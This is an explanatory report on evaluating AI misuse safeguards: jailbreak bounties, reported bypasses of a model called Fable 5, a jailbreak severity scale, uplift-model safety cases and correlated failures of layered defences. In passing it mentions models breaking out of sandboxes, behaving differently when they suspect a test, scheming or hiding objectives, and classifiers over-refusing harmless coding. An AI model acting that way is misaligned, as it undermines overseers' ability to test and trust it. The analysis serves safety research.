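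Attackers can also spread their work across several accounts or companies. FAR.AI's press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), points out that someone refused by one model can take the request to another. An investigator at the first company would see a refusal and might reasonably close the case. Companies can find such attackers only by sharing information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page lists an information-sharing agreement from March 2025 and a progress update from February 2026.

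Bounties can continue after release. Anthropic opened one on HackerOne for jailbreaks of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards when the model returned in July. *Anthropic Cyber Jailbreak Bug Bounty & Severity Framework* (2026), a post on the Spanish security blog El lado del mal, calls this a big change in how seriously companies take jailbreaks and notes that OpenAI's bug bounty for ChatGPT did not yet accept them. A bounty won't attract someone who would rather use a jailbreak or sell it elsewhere. A lack of reports to an open-ended programme is also little evidence that the safeguards work, unless the organisers know how many people tried and for how long, as they did for the bounty before release.

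Some outsiders report weaknesses without being asked. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it. They also describe the lack of a safe reporting channel, which probably keeps some discoveries from the people who could act on them.

Developers also publish reports on misuse they have stopped. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which assesses AI companies' safety practices, credits OpenAI with doing so regularly. Such reports can show red teams how real offenders behave, which may differ from what the testers imagined, and a documented case can disprove a claim that nobody gets past the safeguards. But the reports include only people who were caught, and the company chooses which cases to publish, so a short list of cases can't show that few people get past the safeguards. If one report describes twice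 as many cases as the last, misuse may have doubled, or the investigators may have become better at finding it.

### Two reports about Claude Fable 5

The best-documented weakness found after a model's launch was in Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026 with safeguards against cyberattacks. Researchers at Amazon found a way to prompt it to identify several software vulnerabilities, and in one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. The US government learned of their report and on 12 June imposed export controls that led to the model's suspension. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

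In the meantime, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The classifier also interrupts harmless coding and debugging more often. The Miami Herald reports that CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, tested and approved the new safeguards before the government lifted the controls. Besides the bounty, Anthropic said it was setting up a team to monitor its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock.

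The model was unavailable for nearly three weeks, but this isn't a good measure of how long the repair took, because Anthropic and the government also had to review Amazon's evidence and agree on a solution. Anthropic doesn't say when the classifier was ready.

The remaining 1% could matter if attackers can keep trying. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. However, Anthropic says that the few answers that get through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker, and a hundred blocked attempts from one account ought to attract an investigator's attention.

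Anthropic argues that the bypass was minor. It found that less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. This is good evidence that the answers in Amazon's report gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere. It is weaker evidence that the technique posed little risk, because the comparison covers only the vulnerabilities in the report, and someone else might have used the technique on harder ones. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of Fable 5's unique abilities, but it had a strong commercial interest in getting the model back on sale.

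In the other report, also from June 2026, an AI researcher claimed in a public post to have jailbroken Fable 5. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that the post showed no jailbreak, that the researcher had only coaxed the model into continuing after it had refused, and that this is possible with nearly all large language models. The company's strongest protections are separate classifiers, and it said a true jailbreak would have to get past these and provide meaningful help with something like a bioweapon or a sophisticated cyberattack.

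This is a reasonable definition for deciding how urgently to respond. But Anthropic concedes in its reply that refusal training, one of the layers it relies on, fails under a well-known kind of pressure. Anyone assessing the whole system should give that layer less weight and ask for more evidence about the classifiers.

### Grading jailbreaks

Both disputes were partly about how serious a jailbreak has to be before it matters, and the industry had no agreed scale for severity. Later in 2026, the Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of the Jailbreak Rating Framework, a scale for jailbreaks of cybersecurity safeguards. Business Standard reports that the framework is meant to help organisations decide which weaknesses to fix first.

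According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, an assessor scores a jailbreak from zero to three on each of four dimensions. The first two in the table measure severity, and the other two measure likelihood.

| Dimension | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No better than existing models and tools | About as capable as the model without safeguards |
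| Capability scope | Works for only one action or target | Works for at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack without a redesign |
| Ease of deployment | Needs a skilled person to steer the model | Lets a novice automate an attack with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Takes a lot of money, privileged access or special infrastructure to find | Anyone can look it up |

The assessor combines the severity and likelihood scores into a final rating from low to critical. Capability gain matters most and limits how far the other scores can move the rating. Suppose a jailbreak that anyone can find online gets a model to knock a website offline by flooding it with traffic. The jailbreak might score three for discovery and three for deployment. But people already sell this service on the black market, so if the model does it no better, the capability gain is zero and the rating stays low. The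 Forum stresses that a jailbreak with zero capability gain can still be harmful, and that companies should still handle it under their usual policies.

The standard of comparison changes as other tools improve. A similar draft, published in July by Anthropic, a founding member of the Forum, gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw then, when no other tool could, would have received a high score. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

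This makes sense for deciding what to repair first, because a repair achieves little if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. But it makes the rating a poor measure of how well a safeguard works. A jailbreak's score can fall because a competitor releases a model with weaker safeguards. If several companies' models give the same harmful help, each company can score its own jailbreak at zero because the help is available from the others. The Forum is accepting comments until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on the framework before then.

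### What a quick repair shows

A developer that repairs a jailbreak within days has shown that it can respond. But users were exposed from the moment an attacker found the weakness, and the developer counts only the days since somebody noticed it. Suppose attackers find six new universal jailbreaks a year, and the developer takes an average of 60 days to notice each one and one day to repair it. On average, about one jailbreak would be open at any time (6 × 61 ÷ 365 ≈ 1). Halving the repair time would hardly change this, while noticing in 30 days would roughly halve it. Any assumption that a developer responds within a month therefore has to include the time it takes to notice.

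The speed of a repair also doesn't show how many weaknesses are left. By the end of 2025, companies had been repairing jailbreaks for years, and Davies's team could still break every system it tested, though it took much longer to find a jailbreak than before. That increase in time is better evidence of progress than any number of repairs. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make a model fully robust, and notes that ordinary software flaws are easier to find and patch than jailbreaks.

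A developer could estimate the total number of jailbreaks with the method ecologists use to estimate how many fish are in a lake without catching them all. Suppose a red team finds 12 jailbreaks, and bounty participants working separately find 10, including 4 that the red team also found. The red team therefore found 40% of the participants' jailbreaks. If it also found 40% of all jailbreaks, there would be about 30 in total (12 ÷ 0.4). The two groups have found 18 between them, so about 12 would remain undiscovered.

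The real number of jailbreaks is probably higher than the estimate, because both groups tend to find the easy ones first, which inflates the overlap. If the two groups had found exactly the same jailbreaks, that could mean few were left to find or that both had read the same forums. The estimate also goes out of date when the developer retrains the classifier, since the new version may miss attacks that the old one caught.

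## Combining the evidence into a safety case

A developer who estimates that 12 jailbreaks remain undiscovered also needs to estimate how long an attacker would take to find one, and how many attackers would keep looking that long, before deciding whether to release the model. A safety case combines such evidence into a single argument, in which broad claims rest on narrower ones and the narrowest rest on test results or expert judgement. A reader who doubts one result can then see which conclusions depend on it.

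### The UK AI Security Institute's five steps

The UK AI Security Institute sets out five steps for gathering the evidence for a safety case. The first is to state what the safeguards must achieve. Most companies have a usage policy that forbids, say, using the model for cyberattacks. The Institute suggests turning this into a requirement that the safeguards prevent such use, which makes misuse the developer's failure as well as the user's. The requirement should also name the attackers it covers.

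Second, the developer describes its access, system and maintenance safeguards, though it may withhold commercially sensitive details from some readers. Third, it documents evidence that the safeguards are sufficient, which can include red-team results for the whole system or its parts, tests on fixed datasets, and automated attacks. Fourth, it plans how to repeat the assessment, because new jailbreaks appear after release. Finally, it decides whether the evidence and the plan together show that the requirement is met. Ideally, it also shows its reasoning to outsiders and publishes a redacted version.

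These steps don't settle how much evidence is enough. If a red team took 40 hours to get past the safeguards, nobody can say whether that is good or bad without knowing how much harm would follow from safeguards of that strength. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents the example safety case by Clymer and colleagues, some of whom work at the Institute, as one way to link evaluation results to harm, though not the only one.

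### From red-team hours to days of delay

The developer in Clymer and colleagues' example is hypothetical, and the figures don't describe any real product. The developer's model could help a novice cause large-scale harm by one particular route, so the developer can't argue that the model lacks this ability. It argues instead that, with safeguards in place, the assistant doesn't raise the expected amount of large-scale harm by more than a threshold, T.

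To set T, the developer must turn a phrase like "high risk" into a number. For illustration, *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines unacceptable risk as at least a 1 in 10 million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people. No red team could measure a probability that small directly, so the developer needs a risk model that links what it can measure to that harm.

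The measurable part of the safety case is how much time the safeguards add to an attacker's work. Experts on the threat write a set of requests that a novice would need answered to cause harm by a given route. Each red-teamer tries to get them answered, in any order and any wording, and the developer plots the number answered against the hours spent. If a red-teamer found a universal jailbreak after 50 hours, their curve would stay nearly flat until then and rise steeply afterwards.

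The developer tests account bans separately, because a red team that kept losing its accounts would spend little time looking for jailbreaks. So red-teamers keep their accounts, but each ban they would have received adds time to their score. A second team finds out how much time to add by trying to get new accounts past the identity check, and experts adjust the figure for illegal methods that the team can't try.

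The test also has to account for daily retraining. In real use, a novice with a jailbreak can act on only a few answers a day, so the developer may block the jailbreak before the novice has gained much. A red-teamer could use the same jailbreak to finish the whole set of requests in an afternoon. During the test, the developer therefore retrains its safeguards after every three answered requests or every 24 hours, whichever comes first. It chose three because its experts think that is the most a novice could use in a day.

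Finally, the developer combines the curves into E(r), the total time an attacker needs to evade the safeguards for r requests. E(r) is a distribution, because some attackers are quicker or luckier than others.

### From days of delay to expected harm

The next part of the argument is the uplift model, which Clymer and colleagues use to turn time into risk. The risk in any given situation is

risk = aD ∫ p(t) f(t) dt, taken over all times t from zero upwards

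Here a is the expected number of attempts per year and D is the expected damage from each successful one. The function f(t) is the probability density of the time attackers are willing to invest, and p(t) is the chance that an attempt succeeds if the attacker invests time t. The integral multiplies the chance of success at each length of time by the share of attackers who would invest that long, and adds up the results.

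Three versions of p(t) are needed: p_none for a world in which nobody has released the assistant, p_pre for the assistant without safeguards, and p_post for the assistant with them. Experts estimate the first two. The third comes from the red team's results through the equation

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

where r is the number of requests made so far and Q is the number that a novice with an unprotected assistant would make per day. Without safeguards, r requests take r/Q days. With them, the same requests take r/Q + E(r) days, and at that point the attacker has the same chance of success.

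Suppose an attacker needs answers to 100 requests and makes five a day. This takes 20 days without safeguards and 80 with them, because evading the safeguards adds 60 days. Suppose also that experts estimate that 40% of attackers would spend at least 20 days, but only 5% would spend at least 80. An attacker who finishes has a 10% chance of success, and one who gives up earlier has none. The chance that an attempt succeeds is 0.4 × 10% = 4% without safeguards and 0.05 × 10% = 0.5% with them. The safeguards prevent seven eighths of the successes, even though a patient attacker can get every request answered.

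With 20 attempts a year and £500 million of damage per success, the expected damage is £400 million a year without safeguards and £50 million with them. But some attackers would have succeeded without any AI, so the developer subtracts the risk in a world without the assistant:

uplift = risk with the protected assistant − risk with no assistant

Suppose the same work takes 100 days from books and websites, 3% of attackers would spend that long, and those who finish again have a 10% chance. Then 0.3% of attempts would succeed anyway, causing £30 million of expected damage a year. The uplift is £20 million with safeguards and £370 million without. If T is £25 million, the developer can release the protected model but not the unprotected one. (The paper's formula for the risk with no assistant prints p_pre, but its own definitions call for p_none.)

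If evasion took 90 days instead of 60, the protected assistant would be slower than the books, at 110 days. The formula could then give a negative uplift, because it assumes that attackers keep using the assistant however slow it is. In practice they would go back to the books, and the uplift would be about zero.

The spread of E(r) can matter more than its average. Suppose half the attackers find a working jailbreak on a forum and lose no time, while the other half need 120 days. The average is still 60 days, but the first half now succeed 4% of the time, so at least 2% of all attempts succeed, four times the earlier figure. A report that gives only the average time to a jailbreak therefore omits the most important input to the uplift model, which is the spread.

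Measures outside the AI system can also reduce the uplift. If hospitals or software companies halved the damage from a successful attack, D and the uplift would both halve.

### Keeping the claim true after release

A calculation made before release goes out of date, so the developer adopts three policies. It doesn't release a model whose estimated risk exceeds T. It continues the red-team exercise throughout the model's life, partly through a bounty, and gives the team enough money to buy any jailbreak that a novice could afford. If the developer estimates that the risk will exceed T, it corrects the deployment within a month, by restricting access if nothing else works.

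Clymer and colleagues use a simulation to check whether acting within a month is quick enough. Attempts begin at random times, and on a chosen day a universal jailbreak makes the safeguards useless. With their example settings, the risk takes three months to pass T because attackers need time to use what they learn, so a developer who acts within one month would be in time.

The top claim rests on three others. The first is that the model can push the risk above T only through the route that the developer studied. The second is that the risk through that route stays below T as long as the safeguards and policies remain in place, and the third is that they will remain in place. Nearly all of the detail in the example supports the second claim. The developer supports the first with expert assessment of capability tests, so the calculation would omit any harmful route that the experts overlooked.

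### Representative requests and capable attackers

The time curves mean little if real attackers would make different requests from those in the test. The outline of the case gives one item of evidence that the test requests are representative, "Expert assessment". Clymer and colleagues do advise that the set should cover each stage of the route in the proportions a real attacker would need, and that the developer should hide it from the staff who build the safeguards. If the real requests are too dangerous to show to red-teamers, the developer can use safer substitutes, but it has to show that the safeguards treat them the same way as the real requests.

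The choice of requests can change the result a lot, as it did in the Constitutional Classifiers bounty. A developer could strengthen this premise with records of what novices ask when they work on a harmless version of the task. It could also have a second group of experts write a set of requests without seeing the first set. If the red team needed 60 days for one set and 15 for the other, the argument would depend too much on the first group's judgement.

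Some kinds of harm can be carried out in too many ways for any set of test tasks to cover. For malware, Clymer and colleagues suggest testing a task that is especially easy or especially close to legitimate work. If attackers can't get help with that task, they probably can't get help with the rest. This inference also needs evidence, such as a test of the same safeguards on a random selection of other malware tasks.

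The case also assumes that the average red-teamer is more competent than the average novice attacker. The developer hires people with a record of defeating safeguards, pays them well for success and ensures they own no shares in the company. These are good reasons to expect a strong team, but they don't measure its strength. The developer could test the assumption directly by giving real novices the same requests and checking whether their curves lie below the team's.

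Averages also matter less once attackers share their methods. The continuing red team can search for public jailbreaks, but there are none before release. After release, the developer could record who finds each jailbreak first. If outsiders usually find them before the red team does, E(r) is too high and the case understates the risk.

### Numbers from experts

No test of the safeguards can check the experts' estimates of how many attackers there will be and how long they will keep trying. Clymer and colleagues describe the uplift model as a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters", but think an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none.

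In the worked example, the developer could release the model because experts thought 5% of attackers would spend 80 days. If the true share were 6% and nothing else changed, the expected damage would rise to £60 million and the uplift to £30 million, which is above T. No survey of would-be attackers could distinguish 5% from 6%. The uplift is especially sensitive to such errors because it is a small difference between two larger, uncertain numbers.

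The formula also uses the same number of attempts with and without the assistant, because Clymer and colleagues assume that the assistant affects risk only by changing how long an attempt takes. But a capable assistant might encourage people to try who otherwise wouldn't. If its release raised attempts from 20 to 30 a year, the uplift in the example would be £45 million instead of £20 million, with the same safeguards.

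The best evidence for the success rates would come from trials that give some participants the model and others only ordinary resources such as a search engine. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) points out that red-team reports rarely include a group without the model, so most don't measure how much risk the model adds. A single trial wouldn't be enough. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) warns that the results depend on who takes part, how long they have and which tasks they attempt, and that people often rely on such studies without knowing when the findings no longer apply.

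Trials can't show how many people will attempt an attack or how determined they will be. For these estimates, the developer can at least ask several groups of experts independently and publish the uplift for the whole range of their answers. In the example, a range of 4% to 8% for the share who would spend 80 days gives an uplift between £10 million and £50 million. Publishing only "£20 million, below the threshold" would hide that range. *Defeater Cards* (2026), a paper on safety cases in general, notes that people can manipulate even numerical measures of confidence to create an illusion of rigour.

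A developer could protect itself by choosing the most pessimistic value for everything, but Clymer and colleagues warn that overly cautious evaluations may "cry wolf" and burden companies unnecessarily. People would then presumably take the next warning less seriously.

### A month to repair

In the outline of the case, the month starts when the developer identifies a rising risk, but a footnote includes the time needed to notice it. Under the outline's definition, a developer that took 60 days to notice a jailbreak and another 30 to repair it would keep its promise but use up all three months allowed in the simulation.

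Other settings would allow much less time. In the worked example, an attacker with a jailbreak needs 20 days, so one who starts within ten days of its discovery can finish before a repair on day 30. With 20 attempts a year, an average of about half an attempt would begin in those ten days. An attempt begun then would have a 4% chance of success instead of 0.5%. This adds about £10 million to the year's expected damage and raises the uplift from £20 million to £30 million. Attackers already partway through would add more. The simulation also assumes that a public jailbreak doesn't attract extra attempts, though it might well.

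Clymer and colleagues admit that they chose one month arbitrarily, and their evidence for it is the developer's own policy. They suggest that developers practise responding to new risks before release. In the most useful drill, a colleague would start using a new jailbreak without telling the response team, and time how long the team takes to notice it and to block it. A dozen such drills would be better evidence than a written commitment.

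### Harms that need only a few answers

The argument relies on safeguards making a long project longer, so it applies much less well to harms that need little help from a model. Suppose an attack requires three answers instead of 100. If evasion time rises in proportion to the number of requests, getting three answers would take less than two days, and almost anyone planning an attack would spend that long. A single lucky jailbreak could also supply all three before the next daily retraining.

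Bans give little protection when an attacker needs only a few successful requests, because the attacker may finish before the developer has seen enough suspicious requests to act. The red team's results are also less reliable in these cases, because the time needed for a few successes varies more by chance than the time needed for a hundred does.

The uplift model excludes quick attacks by assuming that nobody succeeds in less than two weeks. That may be reasonable for making a biological weapon, but much less so for some cyberattacks. Clymer and colleagues say that their case is hard to justify where a small number of requests can cause significant harm, and they leave fast-moving threats as an open question. For these harms, a developer would need evidence that attackers almost never get even one useful answer, which is a far stricter requirement than showing that attackers are delayed.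 Without that evidence, the developer would have to limit who can use the capability.

### Layers that fail together

The hypothetical developer uses several safeguards so that one can catch what another misses, an approach engineers call defence in depth. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) argues that AI needs this approach because no single technique guarantees enough safety. It draws a comparison with nuclear plants, which have surveillance and emergency plans as well as reliable reactors. But according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), everyone recommends layers without saying what a layer is worth.

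If two safeguards each miss 5% of attacks and their failures are independent, 0.25% of attacks (0.05 × 0.05) get past both. If the same attacks defeat both, 5% get past, and the second safeguard adds nothing. Each safeguard's own miss rate is 5% in both cases, so a developer can't distinguish between them by testing each safeguard alone.

Between these extremes, the joint miss rate for two safeguards that each miss a share m is

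joint miss rate = m² + φm(1 − m)

where φ is the correlation between their failures. It is 0 when the failures are unrelated and 1 when both fail on exactly the same attacks. With m at 5%, a correlation of only 0.1 raises the joint rate from 0.25% to about 0.7%. The correlation can also be negative, if each safeguard is unusually good at catching what the other misses, and the pair then does better than 0.25%.

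Components built separately can still fail together. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which programmers worked independently from the same specification. Their programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would explain, because people with similar training make similar mistakes in the same hard places. The paper also cites a later study that found the same pattern in code from 12 AI models. Taking a majority vote among five programs improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if the programs had failed independently.

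AI safeguards may have even more in common. Sharma and colleagues trained their input and output classifiers on data from a single constitution, so both might miss a kind of request that the constitution's writers hadn't thought of.

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) measures how far defences against jailbreaks miss the same attacks. The most strongly correlated pair was two probes that read different layers of the same network, with a φ of 0.646. If two safeguards with that correlation each missed 5% of attacks, both would miss about 3.3% of them, or 13 times the rate for independent safeguards. Yet this correlation was only 0.026 above the study's baseline for pairs with no shared weakness in how they work, so most of it may reflect that some attacks are harder for any safeguard to catch. One of the probes was also better at distinguishing two collections of harmless text than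 at recognising harm, so part of the overlap may come from quirks in the data.

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) describes a test of seven stacked defences against an adaptive attacker. Which pair of defences seemed to share a weakness depended on how the researchers labelled the answers, so they couldn't identify the cause. A developer can measure joint failures directly without knowing their cause, but it needs to know the cause to predict whether a new safeguard will fail along with the old ones.

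To measure how often safeguards fail together, the developer has to send each attack to every safeguard, including attacks that a red team designed against only one of them. For two safeguards, the joint miss rate is the first's miss rate multiplied by the second's miss rate on attacks that beat the first, whether or not their failures are independent. When Sharma and colleagues reran the bounty's queries, adding the output classifier cut the success rate from 2% to 0.5%. The classifier therefore missed about a quarter of the attacks that had beaten the other safeguards. The multiplication should use that figure rather than the classifier's miss rate on ordinary test prompts.

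Clymer and colleagues mostly avoid the problem because their red team attacks the safeguards together. However, they measure the burden that account bans place on attackers separately, then add it to the red team's result. A criminal who sold working jailbreaks along with a supply of verified accounts would make it easier both to get past the other safeguards and to replace banned accounts, and the separate tests would miss this combined effect.

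Timm and colleagues recommend independent filters for a model's input, reasoning and output, and compare them to the engines of a plane that can land safely after losing one. But a shared weakness could defeat all the filters, just as contaminated fuel can stop both engines.

### Objections from safety engineers

Safety cases came to AI from other industries, and some specialists in those industries think that AI researchers use the name without following the method. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) compares the traditional practice with the versions that AI researchers have proposed since 2024. It mainly criticises earlier work, including a general framework by Clymer and others, but much of the criticism also applies to the misuse example.

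Feakins and colleagues' main complaint is that AI safety cases begin too late. The argument that an aircraft engine is safe rests on careful decisions throughout its design as well as on successful test flights. An AI developer that tests a finished model and finds no problems has supplied only the last part of such an argument. Feakins and colleagues want the case to start before training and continue until the developer retires the model. A log would record each hazard and the developer's response, and a named person would accept any remaining risk.

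The misuse example is less open to this objection than many, because its red team keeps working after release. But it starts from a model that already has dangerous knowledge and covers only whether the safeguards can contain it. If the case also covered training, the developer would have to explain why it left hazardous material in the data, even though O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering it out has little downside.

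British safety law also sets a different standard. A company must make risks "as low as reasonably practicable", which means reducing them until the cost of doing more is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The hypothetical developer, by contrast, can stop once the uplift is below the threshold T, even if another £10,000 of work would halve it.

Feakins and colleagues also criticise AI safety cases that attach evidence directly to a claim without an argument for why the evidence supports it. The example does this when it puts "Expert assessment" under a claim with no explanation. This risks what safety engineers call "paper safety", in which the document becomes a formality that confirms a decision already made.

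Buhl and colleagues defend safety cases partly by comparing them with fixed rules. A regulator who doesn't yet know which precautions work can't write good rules, but with a safety case the developer chooses the methods and has to show that they are enough. The system counts as unsafe until the argument succeeds. Writing the argument down also exposes gaps and shows what would change if a safeguard failed. They concede that fixed rules are easier for outsiders to scrutinise and usually cheaper for companies to follow. They also acknowledge complaints that safety cases give a false sense of assurance, and that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners think they do.

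A different objection comes from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation where Clymer worked when he co-wrote the example. In its *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, Ryan Greenblatt argues that companies should publish reports that gather all the evidence about their current risks. He expects that an emphasis on safety cases would mostly produce bad ones and make employees less likely to look for evidence of danger. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is meant to gather such evidence throughout development.

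This is a fair description of good practice, but it doesn't answer Greenblatt's worry about what companies will do under commercial pressure. He suggests a compromise that seems sensible, in which a company would include its safety case in a wider risk report, along with criticism of it. Even a weak case is useful there, because it shows outsiders which number to challenge. Before seeing the calculation, few readers would have guessed that a release might depend on whether 5% or 6% of attackers would persist for 80 days.

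Outside reviewers can also check a safety case, as they did with one from Google DeepMind, which argued that a model was incapable of scheming, or secretly pursuing its own aims. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) recommends that developers say how confident they are in the main claim, or at least which parts they think are weakest, and that reviewers form their own view before seeing this assessment. DeepMind had listed important objections to its own argument but maintained that the case would hold for the near future. The reviewers argue that nobody can accept the remaining risk while such objections are unanswered.

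By that standard, the misuse example is candid but incomplete. Clymer and colleagues say that some of the uplift model's assumptions are false, though they believe a developer can make all of them err on the side of caution. They don't rank the assumptions by how much each affects the result. In the worked example, the persistence of attackers would rank near the top, and it is also among the hardest to test.

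## Why the stronger methods are rarely used

Clymer and colleagues had to use a hypothetical developer to show what a full safety case for misuse would contain. Real developers publish less, though how much less depends on the method. They commonly use adversarial training as a defence but seldom report how much of a model's resistance comes from it. Google has put probes into its Gemini products, and OpenAI uses them to monitor its own AI agents. Certificates are rarely used outside research, partly because nobody has defined harm precisely enough to prove much about it.

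### What the developers report

Developers publish much of their evidence in system cards, which describe the tests a company ran on a model before releasing it. In its June 2026 card for Fable 5, Anthropic concluded that breaking the model's cybersecurity safeguards was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". The bypass that Amazon's researchers found came to light within three days of the release. It may have been as minor as Anthropic says, but nobody could tell from the words "extremely difficult" whether to expect such a bypass within days or years.

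Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 says the model's cyber safeguards are about as robust as those on Fable 5.1, and that the company has found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. The card's summary of these results doesn't give the number of attackers or the hours they worked, which a reader would need to calculate an upper limit.

Anthropic made the same comparison in November, when it said the safeguards on its new model, Fable 5.2, were as robust as Fable 5.1's, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). That claim would be equally true whether an expert needed about four hours or about four hundred to defeat each model's safeguards.

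Anthropic was more exact about how often the safeguards interfere with users' requests. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, including about 60% fewer in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology. Three evaluators, the UK AI Security Institute, METR and Frontier Design, tested the underlying model before release, but that doesn't mean they attacked Fable's classifiers, which are separate from the model.

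OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the company and government testers jointly red-teamed its safeguards against biological misuse. CAISI also looked for security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on websites for its user. The testers found two flaws and at first thought attackers couldn't exploit them, but after more analysis they built an attack that worked about half the time. In a shorter exercise, they might have recorded both flaws as harmless.

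Google DeepMind has published detailed error rates for its probes, including unfavourable ones. In its best-known safety case, however, it argues that a model can't scheme, which is a separate issue from misuse. Anthropic also comes closest to a safety case when it writes about misalignment. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) sets out that argument in eight numbered claims, with a list of limitations.

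| Developer | Examples of outsiders who have attacked its safeguards | Probes | Closest thing to a safety case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | UK AI Security Institute, CAISI, FAR.AI | Tried on a month of real traffic | Numbered claims about misalignment |
| OpenAI | UK AI Security Institute, CAISI, FAR.AI | Monitor its own agents | Safety cases during model development |
| Google DeepMind | FAR.AI | In Gemini products | A case that a model can't scheme |

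The arguments in the last column mostly concern what a model might do unprompted, not what a user might do with it.

### Missing denominators

Kaur made a preliminary review of nine documents that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published about their models. Only one result came with exact counts of both the harmful outcomes and the trials. This was presumably Anthropic's test of Claude 2. None of the documents gave the correlation between trials, so readers can't calculate an effective sample size.

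The documents date from 2023 to May 2025, so the review doesn't cover any 2026 models. Anthropic has also shown that a developer can publish such counts, since its papers on Constitutional Classifiers give the numbers of participants, queries and successful reports. But those are research papers about a defence, and Kaur's complaint is about the documents companies issue when they release a model.

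Kaur proposes a form with 22 entries for developers to fill in for each kind of harm, and says it needs no data that they don't already have. Developers do have the number of trials and failures, but they lack the data for some other entries, such as how far the test prompts differ from real attacks, since Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks. A shorter form would give readers most of the benefit by stating what counted as a trial, the number of trials and failures, and how often the same testers beat an unprotected model.

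Kaur also wants developers to register their decision rule before testing. A company that has promised to delay a release if anyone finds a universal jailbreak within 40 hours can't decide afterwards that lasting 30 hours was good enough. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz makes a similar complaint in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* about how Anthropic judges whether a model is dangerous enough to need stricter safeguards. The biology scores rise with each model, and each time Anthropic finds that they haven't risen enough. Mowshowitz agrees with the latest decision but asks how high the scores would have had to be to change it.

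### The audit gap

The shortage of evidence matters more if laws assume that the evidence exists. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that governments now ask for evidence of properties that no test of a model's outputs can establish, such as the absence of hidden objectives.

Seth and Sankarapu rank an assessor's access to a model in five levels. At the lowest, the assessor sends prompts and reads the answers. The second level adds the developer's documents, the third adds some of the model's internal data, and the fourth adds its weights and training process. At the highest, a state uses its legal powers to gain access. For each law or guideline, they compare the level of access its evidence requires with the level outside assessors usually get. They call the difference the audit gap.

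They applied this to 21 instruments, of which 17 are national or international measures adopted since 2019 and four are included for comparison. An instrument is green if outsiders can routinely check what it requires, amber if they could do so under special arrangements, and red if hardly any outsider has the access needed. Three instruments are red, sixteen are amber, and one has no colour. Singapore's testing toolkit, AI Verify, does best, falling between green and amber, because its own tests can support most of its claims.

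Seth and Sankarapu's colour ratings are less objective than their method suggests. Article 55 of the EU AI Act and California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable models, both rely on prompts and documents. The formula should therefore give them the same gap, but the first is rated amber and the second red. The difference seems to come from how hard Seth and Sankarapu think it is to verify each law's safety claims. They checked only four of the 21 instruments against the original legal texts, and they acknowledge that the coding is partly a judgement.

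The central argument is that a model that hides an objective during tests produces the same record as a model that never had one, so more tests of the same kind can't tell them apart.

Misuse is easier to observe than hidden behaviour. When the school's homework assistant prints next month's exam answers, any teacher who sees the page knows that the safeguard has failed. Teachers could not tell from watching the assistant whether it secretly favoured one pupil when no teacher was watching. With misuse, the hard part is finding the input that produces the harmful answer. Seth and Sankarapu accept that output tests are often adequate for limited claims, such as robustness against specified inputs. The claim that no universal jailbreak exists is not limited in this way, but a red team can support the narrower claim that a skilled team with these tools needed at least 40 hours to find one.

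Test results may not show how a model handles real misuse if it behaves differently when it recognises a test. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 more often expressed suspicion that they were being evaluated than any other recent Claude model did. Separate classifiers should be less affected, since their job is the same whoever sends the request.

Seth and Sankarapu propose a pilot in which developers add evidence from inside the model. Their example is the claim that a model reliably refuses to give detailed help with making bioweapons. The developer would supply an experiment that disables parts of the model to see whether refusals fall, a comparison of the model before and after safety training, and a probe. An independent assessor would repeat the tests in a sealed computing environment and publish the results, good or bad.

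In the pilot, the probe must score a random prompt of the kind it should detect higher than a random prompt of another kind at least 95% of the time. This minimum standard is lower than it sounds, because if the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a probe that only just passes will catch half the harmful prompts when it flags 1% of harmless ones. The three kinds of evidence also concern refusals inside the model, while Anthropic, for one, relies most on classifiers outside it. The promise to publish whatever happens is the most useful part for testing defences against misuse, and developers could apply it to red-team exercises without using interpretability.

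### Computing cost, over-refusal and immature science

A developer that counted its trials can publish the number for free, so neither the cost of computing nor the difficulty of the science explains why a report would omit it. These factors help more to explain why the other methods are rarely used.

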